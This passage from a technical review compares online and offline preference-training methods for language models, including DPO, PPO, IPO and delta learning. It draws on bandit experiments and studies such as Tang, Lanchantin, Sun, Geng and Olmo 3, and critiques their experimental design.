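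A cleaner comparison uses the same UltraFeedback responses with two sets of labels. Averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of using one overall rating, raised the score from 60.3 to 61.0. Better labels for existing responses therefore raised the score as much as switching from DPO to PPO did on average.

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using the same labelled data and starting model. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. They report that the difference is statistically significant, and a paired test on the five averages gives a p-value of about 0.04. But each method has only one average score per dataset, so the test can't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

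The average also hides gains and losses. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain the gain in reasoning. A bandit has a single reward, so it can't show a trade-off like this.

The 0.7-point gap between PPO and DPO doesn't measure the value of on-policy data alone, because PPO also uses a different loss and a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the data better by using the DPO loss throughout, but their gap of about six points comes from smaller models and a single task.

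### What the bandits omit, and how that could bias the results

Bandits with one score per arm leave out the effects of shared parameters. When parameters are shared, training that pushes down a bad response can also lower the probability of a similar good one, so these bandits probably make offline DPO look safer than it is. They can also make offline data look less useful than it is, because a model with shared parameters can learn something about responses that nobody compared. The relative size of these opposing biases will depend on how similar the responses are.

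Using the true reward tends to favour on-policy methods, because it adds information with every sample and contains no mistakes for the policy to exploit. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the effect of reward-model quality. Li and colleagues do fit a reward model, but in their linear bandits it has exactly the right features, which a developer can't count on.

With real reward models, better scoring doesn't always produce a much better policy. Ivison and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from the starting model. The 13-billion-parameter reward model raised average performance by 5.8 points and the 70-billion-parameter one by 10.3. When they used the same two reward models for PPO, the final policies differed by only 0.6 points on the full set of benchmarks. With longer training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising, while scores on school mathematics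 and on following precise instructions fell.

Nearly all of the bandits assume that raters share a single scale of quality. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. If the data compare only A with B and B with C, a Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the model gives all three responses the same reward. With preferences like these, the sampler determines both which response looks best and how quickly the learner finds it. An on-policy learner might never settle, because whichever response it favours usually loses to another. The single-scale assumption therefore makes collecting more comparisons look more reliable than it may be.

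Disagreement between raters can matter even without a cycle. If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the fitted rewards will be equal, although the raters don't consider the two responses equally good. The labels in Tajwar and colleagues' offline-loss experiment are noise-free, so no pair pushes the winner and loser in the wrong direction. This favours losses that push winners and losers far apart.

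The number of possible responses also affects the comparison. With 20 arms, about one in ten uniformly drawn pairs contains the best arm, so even a poor sampler will soon find it. Small bandits therefore tend to make exploration look easier than it is. They can also make imitation look better than it is, as in the one-token bandit where best-of-N beat IPO under R₂. The ten-token bandit has far more possible responses, but it lets the policy improve in stages. On-policy learning may not be able to do this in a harder task such as programming, where a program with a single mistake may receive no reward.

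Counting only updates or labels ignores the time spent generating responses, which again favours on-policy methods. Online IPO took less time than offline IPO in the ten-token bandit, but so small a model takes almost no time to generate ten tokens. Tajwar and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens on the length tasks. A language model that writes long answers or works through difficult problems may need thousands, so on-policy training has to save many more updates to make up for the time spent on sampling.

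### What to check in such an experiment

Each method should receive the same number of labels. Ivison and colleagues met this condition when they compared DPO and PPO, although PPO generated additional responses. In a bandit, every true reward the learner sees should count as a label, so online IPO's lead over offline IPO is hard to interpret.

Each method also needs its own learning rate and a similar amount of tuning. Tajwar and colleagues tuned the learning rate in every bandit experiment. For language models, they list five learning rates and four values of β for DPO, which makes 20 combinations, but only five learning rates for PPO and four for Pref-FT. If they tried every combination, they tested four times as many settings for DPO as for PPO, which may explain some of DPO's lead on the length tasks. Li and colleagues used the same step size for all three methods in each bandit, which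 would have disadvantaged any method that needed a different one.

Several random seeds are necessary, and how a paper reports them matters. The shaded bands in the bandit plots of Tajwar and colleagues show the standard error of the average over five seeds. The standard deviation of individual runs is about 2.2 times as large, so one run could easily fall outside the band. Li and colleagues ran ten seeds but left out the best and worst results, and their charts show no spread.

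Ivison and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without repeated runs. Mixing in the mathematics and coding prompts lowered the average score by 0.4 points for their Llama 2 model, but by 6.9 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, mostly because its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The prompts may really have harmed the second model, or that training run may have failed. (The text also says that DPO did better than PPO with Llama 3, but the scores show the opposite, 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO with a reward model of the same size.)

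The experiment should also vary where the reward peak lies relative to the reference policy. Tajwar and colleagues did this in both their bandit and their length tasks, but they left out the case where the reference policy already gives good responses but the preference data come from a different distribution. A developer who trains a good model on an old dataset from other models could be in this position. The bandits of Li and colleagues use a uniform reference policy, under which no response is rare, so they can't test this factor.

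Finally, a result should hold for more than one kind of policy. On introductory APPS problems, Xu, Fu and colleagues found that PPO scored 0.6 points lower than supervised fine-tuning for models with 7 billion parameters, but 2.7 points higher at 13 billion and 5.8 points higher at 34 billion. Results similarly depend on the policy in the bandit experiments of Li and colleagues. The table gives the shortfall from the best possible average reward, so lower is better. RMB-PO trains on the policy's own responses, and RMB-PO+ does the same with ten times as many prompts.

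| Policy | DPO | RMB-PO | RMB-PO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the reward's features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, with different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural network | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

The order is the same in every row, but the source of the gain over DPO differs. In the linear bandits, more than 80 per cent of the gain came from using the policy's own responses. In the neural bandit, more than half came from the extra prompts. The neural bandit also has more complicated prompts, ten responses instead of four, and 50 labelled pairs instead of 20, so the policy class may not be the only cause of this difference. The two linear bandits differ only in the policy's features, yet RMB-PO's lead over DPO is 0.02 in one and 0.20 in the other.

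## Whether the findings hold in large language models

A result that changes this much with the policy's features may not carry over to a language model with billions of parameters. Most of the language-model tests described so far also come from the same papers as the bandits, and their designers chose tasks to match the bandits. Several studies without a bandit cover the same questions using other models, data and losses. Their results mostly match those of the bandits on stale samples and negative gradients, but in some of these studies a model learned more from other models' responses than from its own.

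### Five explanations for the online advantage

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues trained policies on pairs of responses that the current policy had just generated and another language model had labelled. They reported that human raters preferred these policies' outputs to those of policies trained offline. Their method renewed the responses and the labels together, so the comparison couldn't show which of the two helped.

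Tang and colleagues used the same preference data for online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model replaced human raters and relabelled four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. Offline IPO trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. Online IPO trained the same policy on its own responses, labelled by a second preference model trained on the same pairs. The golden model then compared each policy's responses with those of a strong baseline.

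Online training had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence on all four datasets. Its peak win rate was also higher, though by less on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning can't explain this, because the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting. Poor overlap between the data and the policy is an unlikely cause, because the researchers had fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses from every pair.

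They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied responses | Offline training on all the online run's data, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Pairs written by the final online policy | Hardly better than the starting policy |
| A policy is a worse judge of responses than a preference model | Accuracy as a judge compared with win rate | The preference model was more accurate, but a policy's accuracy didn't predict its win rate |
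| Losses that compare winners with losers suit offline data badly | A loss that only imitates the winner | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed, but slowly |

The shuffling test is the closest match to the bandit experiment on staleness. An offline learner that receives the online run's data in its original order makes the same updates as the online run. Shuffling keeps the responses, labels and loss the same and changes only when each pair appears, so an early step may use responses from the final policy and a late step responses from the starting one. Light shuffling did no visible harm, but heavier shuffling lowered the win rate at a given KL divergence.

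Coverage alone does not easily explain this. Kim and colleagues assume that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss on its pairs, in which case the order of the pairs within a batch does not matter. A policy trained for a few thousand gradient steps may be more sensitive to order. IPO's target also depends on the opponents, and the average opponent in the shuffled data is weaker than those near the end of the online run.

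Coverage explained more in two other cases. With the loss that only imitates the winner, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the gap between shuffled and online training also shrank on two of the three tasks.

The failure of pairs from the final online policy is more surprising, because in a linear bandit, data from a policy close to the target covers the target almost ideally. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the dataset can contain every possible response. Two responses from the same well-trained policy may also be too similar for a comparison between them to be informative.

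Similarity can't be the full explanation, though. The researchers also paired responses from the online policy after 800 steps with responses from after 4,000 steps, which gave a larger contrast but no clear improvement. Pairing responses from the starting policy with responses from the 800-step policy worked much better. The researchers conclude that at least one response in each pair should be close to what the policy generates at the start of training.

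The classification test is relevant to the advantage of separate reward models. Preference models reached 70 to 90 per cent accuracy on their training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70 per cent. The online policies wrote the best responses but scored slightly below 50 per cent on the original pairs, so a policy can write good responses without correctly ranking a fixed set of old ones.

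### Refreshing the generator every hundred steps

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the age of the samples more directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Every s steps, they copied the current weights to the model that generates responses. At s = 1, training is fully online. At s = 100, the last step before the next copy uses responses from a policy that is 99 updates old. In offline training, the generator keeps its starting weights throughout.

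The researchers trained separate models on mathematics and on chat. In mathematics, a program checked each answer against the known solution. In chat, an existing reward model scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate with GPT-4 as judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge.

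| Training | Generator refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | not given | not given | 78.7 | 49.8 |
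| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 steps gave the full benefit of online training. The semi-online and online runs differ too little to rank, especially since the reported errors reflect repeated sampling of answers, not repeated training runs. Lanchantin and colleagues also report that these methods converged at similar speeds.

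The chat results fit this conclusion less well. At s = 10, the AlpacaEval score was close to the online score, but the Arena-Hard score was seven points lower, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. At s = 100, training became too unstable to use. One hundred steps was also a long interval for this task, because 32 steps covered all 1,000 prompts.

In the bandit experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, stale samples did less harm when the reference policy already gave good responses fairly often, which may explain the difference. The starting model solves about half of the Math500 problems, so correct answers are common among its samples. In chat, the reward model gave higher scores to long answers and the policy's responses kept getting longer, so the best-scoring responses were probably unlike the starting model's. But the two tasks also differed in learning rate and other settings,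 so this agreement with the bandit results is suggestive at most.

Another weakness of the comparison is that, in some runs, the researchers updated the reference policy whenever they refreshed the generator. Refreshing more often then also loosens the KL penalty, which could account for part of the online advantage. In mathematics, however, keeping the reference policy fixed could cause online DPO's responses to suddenly become very short and the reward to fall.

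GRPO did about as well as online DPO, so the source of the samples mattered more than the choice between these two losses. The online and semi-online mathematics runs also avoided a large drop in the likelihood of winning responses. Adding a term that directly raised this likelihood did not help. Tang and colleagues found that every method made winning responses from the original dataset less likely, and that offline training did so the most. Both results support the view that offline data worsens likelihood displacement.

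The choice of reward had larger effects than any of these settings. Online DPO on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. A model trained on both tasks at once scored 57.3 per cent and did slightly better on AlpacaEval than the chat-only model.

### When a model learns less from its own responses

The strongest evidence against always using on-policy data comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three language models with DPO for two rounds, using either static or on-policy preference pairs in each round. The static pairs were UltraFeedback responses written by several other models, while the on-policy pairs were written by the model being trained. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds.

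The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate in per cent.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static | Static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
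| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, on-policy pairs improved Llama-3 by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for static pairs. Zephyr gained more from static pairs, improving by 12.7 points, compared with 5.6 for on-policy pairs. Zephyr reached 33.3 per cent when trained on static pairs and then on-policy pairs, 14 points higher than after two rounds of on-policy pairs.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about which responses score well and rarely samples any of them, so it benefits most from diverse responses. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits most from high-quality ones. By this account, Llama-3 started in the second stage, Zephyr moved into it after a round of training on static pairs, and Phi-2 never reached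 it.

One experiment trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3 to separate the quality of the data from its source. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. In the first round, they raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, almost the same as its own responses did. After a round of static pairs, the Llama-3 pairs raised the score by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more static pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Much of the second-round benefit therefore didn't depend on Zephyr writing the responses itself. Its own responses led by four points, but this lead disappeared without the length correction, when the win rates were 37.0 and 36.9 per cent.

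These results fit the coverage theory better than they first seem to. The theory favours on-policy data over data from the reference policy, but a dataset from another model can cover good responses better than either. Zephyr's answers were short at first and more than doubled in average length after training on static pairs. The static data probably contained fuller answers that Zephyr rarely wrote. The bandit experiment by Tajwar and colleagues couldn't include this case because all its offline data came from the reference policy.

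### Locating the boundary

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to find out which stage a model is in before training it:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the model and two from the static dataset.
2. Ask the preference model to judge all four pairings of a model response with a static one.
3. If the model's responses win more than half of all these comparisons, train on on-policy pairs. Otherwise, use the static ones.

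The theory behind this rule uses an ideal distribution in which the difference between two responses' log-probabilities equals the difference between their rewards. For responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the ideal probabilities are about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. The better source of data is the one that ranks more pairs of responses in the same order as this ideal. Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than it gives the other source's responses. A source then ranks a pair in the ideal order exactly when its own response wins, so the better source is the one with more wins.

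At the start, Llama-3's own responses won 62 per cent of comparisons with the static responses, Zephyr's won 40 per cent and Phi-2's won 23 per cent. The printed formula for this score gives the share won by the static responses, but the values in the tables fit only if the score is the model's share. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. With three starting points for each of the five models, the rule picked the better kind of pair in 14 of 15 cases.

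That record is less impressive than it sounds, because nine of the cases involve Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, where the rule always chose static pairs and many differences were around a point or less. The rule failed once, on Zephyr after a round of training with on-policy pairs. Zephyr's responses won 58 per cent of the comparisons, but static pairs raised its score more, by 8.5 points against 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length.

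The rule failed more badly with SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs. Under the rule, Llama-3 should have trained on on-policy data after a round of static pairs, but doing so lowered its win rate from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent. The rule also measures only quality, although according to the theory diversity matters in the first stage. A dataset of excellent but nearly identical answers would win most comparisons and still give DPO little to learn from.

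### Weak responses with a clear difference in quality

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that neither response in a preference pair needs to be as good as the model's own. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses (the "delta"), even when imitating the better one would make the model worse.

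The simplest test measured the number of bold section headings per answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, with nearly every word in its own heading, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the number stayed almost unchanged.

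Offline IPO extrapolated the same way in the hundred-token bandit. When a model exaggerates a difference that is useful only up to a point, it can produce outputs like the answers with 81 headings.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to a full training recipe. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3. Its developers had built a preference dataset from the responses of large models, with GPT-4o as judge. Geng and colleagues kept the dataset's prompts but replaced the responses. They used a small model to generate every preferred response and an even smaller one to generate every rejected response, without a judge.

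| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model scored 57.5 on the same benchmarks, close to the score of the model it helped to improve. In a larger set of 21 pairings, scores rose with the difference in quality until that difference reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The winner's quality mattered up to roughly the level of the model being trained, but much less beyond it.

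A simplified model helps explain why weak teachers can be useful. Geng and colleagues consider a student that classifies points with d coordinates into two groups. The student and its two teachers each divide the points with a straight boundary. The student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label to the weaker one's. When the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel. When they disagree, the stronger teacher is right more often than the weaker one, so the average update contains a useful signal.

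Suppose the student is right 80 per cent of the time and the two teachers 67 and 60 per cent. Imitating either teacher could make the student worse. Training on the difference between the teachers helps if the useful signal is larger than the interference from their errors, which does the most harm when it reinforces the student's own mistakes. In this example, the signal is 0.072 and the interference is typically about 0.62/√d if the errors are unrelated, where d is the number of coordinates. The two are nearly equal with 100 coordinates, but the signal is about 12 times as large with 10,000. Training for too long can still make the student copy the teachers' errors.

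The assumption about unrelated errors matters in practice because language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines biases that can arise when a single pair of models generates all the data. In one comparison, training on data from a single pair raised the average score by 0.55 points, while combining data from many pairs raised it by 1.45. Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from one benchmark, so the benefit of using many pairs may be narrower than the averages suggest.

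Some quality gaps between winning and losing responses also did harm. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one, Tülu's score fell, and both the winning and losing responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that the losing responses were so much better than Tülu's own that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

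The same explanation could apply to the pairs that failed in Tang and colleagues' experiments, where both responses came from the online policy after 800 or 4,000 steps. It would also explain why a losing response from the starting policy worked better. But the pattern isn't strict, since pairing the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 14-billion one didn't lower Tülu's score, even though both models were much larger than Tülu.

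These results don't show that other models' responses are better than on-policy ones, because the main recipe wasn't compared with training on pairs drawn repeatedly from the policy itself. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, and its average score rose by only 0.4 points. That experiment used a different starting model and a fifth as many prompts, so the gain isn't comparable with Tülu's.

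### How Olmo 3 combines offline and on-policy training

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning in a complete training run for Olmo 3, its family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the preference data for the reasoning models came from 200,000 prompts, with Qwen3 32B writing every winning response and Qwen3 0.6B every losing one. The developers trained on these pairs for one pass with DPO and found that stopping early was important. They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, with rewards from automatic checks or a judge model.

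For a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, imitating the winning responses lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. This strongly supports the value of the negative gradient, because both methods used the same winning responses. Those responses came from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, which scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks.

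The developers also tested whether running offline DPO first improves the results of reinforcement learning. The starting model scored 70.1. Offline DPO alone raised the score to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Zephyr's best result also came from training on static pairs and then on-policy ones. But the developers' scores come from single runs, the reinforcement learning lasted only 1,000 steps, and the two methods learned from different sources of information. The developers later trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 2,300 steps without reaching a limit, so on-policy training might have gained more if it had run longer.

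The benefits of reinforcement learning also varied by task. It raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct from 23.3 to 57.9 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8. The preference data for the Instruct models combined delta pairs with pairs that a judge chose from many models' responses, and the two kinds complemented each other.

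The success of the Qwen pairs seems to conflict with the advice to keep at least one response close to the starting policy, but Qwen responses may not have been very unusual for Olmo 3. Before DPO, the model had been trained on many reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. *Olmo 3* does not report how likely the Qwen responses were under the policy.

The reinforcement-learning stage also worked with stale samples. Separate machines generated responses while the policy trained, and they received new weights in the middle of responses. One long response could therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Bandit experiments have no equivalent because they treat a response as a single action. According to the report, updating the weights mid-response made generation up to four times as fast without lowering accuracy.

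Developers accept some staleness because generating responses takes more computation than training on them. The ratio was about 14 to 1 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and about 5 to 1 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Predictions and evidence

The last column of the table says whether a study varied the factor in question while holding the main alternatives fixed.

| Prediction from the bandits | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or limits | Direct test? |
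|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly stale samples do little harm | Lanchantin and colleagues in mathematics; light shuffling in Tang and colleagues; *Olmo 3* | Lower Arena-Hard score at s = 10 | Yes, by shuffling; partly in the semi-online runs, where the reference policy could also change |
| Staleness does more harm when good responses are rare | Chat training was unstable at s = 100, but mathematics was not | The two tasks had different settings | No |
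| On-policy data beats offline data close to the reference policy | Tang and colleagues on four datasets; Lanchantin and colleagues on two tasks | A small gap on some datasets | Yes |
| Better coverage explains the on-policy advantage | Shuffled online data matched online training when the loss only imitated winners | Shuffled data did worse with IPO on most datasets | Yes |
| Data from another model can be better if it covers good responses | Zephyr's first round in Sun and colleagues | Llama-3 learned more from its own responses; pairs from the final online policy failed in Tang and colleagues | Partly, because coverage was not measured |
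| Offline data can prepare a policy for on-policy training | Zephyr; *Olmo 3* | Two on-policy rounds were best for Llama-3 | Yes for Zephyr and Llama-3; partly for Olmo 3 |
| A negative gradient lets a policy improve on what it could imitate | Geng and colleagues; *Olmo 3* | Some pairs from much stronger models did harm | Yes |
| Contrasting pairs speed up learning | Scores rose with the quality difference in Geng and colleagues | The gains levelled off; contrast alone didn't help in Tang and colleagues | No, because neither study tested the bandits' sampling rules |
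| Offline training lowers the likelihood of winning responses more | Tang and colleagues; no large drop in the online mathematics runs | The size of the drop depends on the dataset | Yes in Tang and colleagues |
| On-policy sampling can explore too little | Responses became much less varied in the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues | Accuracy still rose | Partly, because the researchers tried a bonus for varied output but struggled to keep the variety stable |
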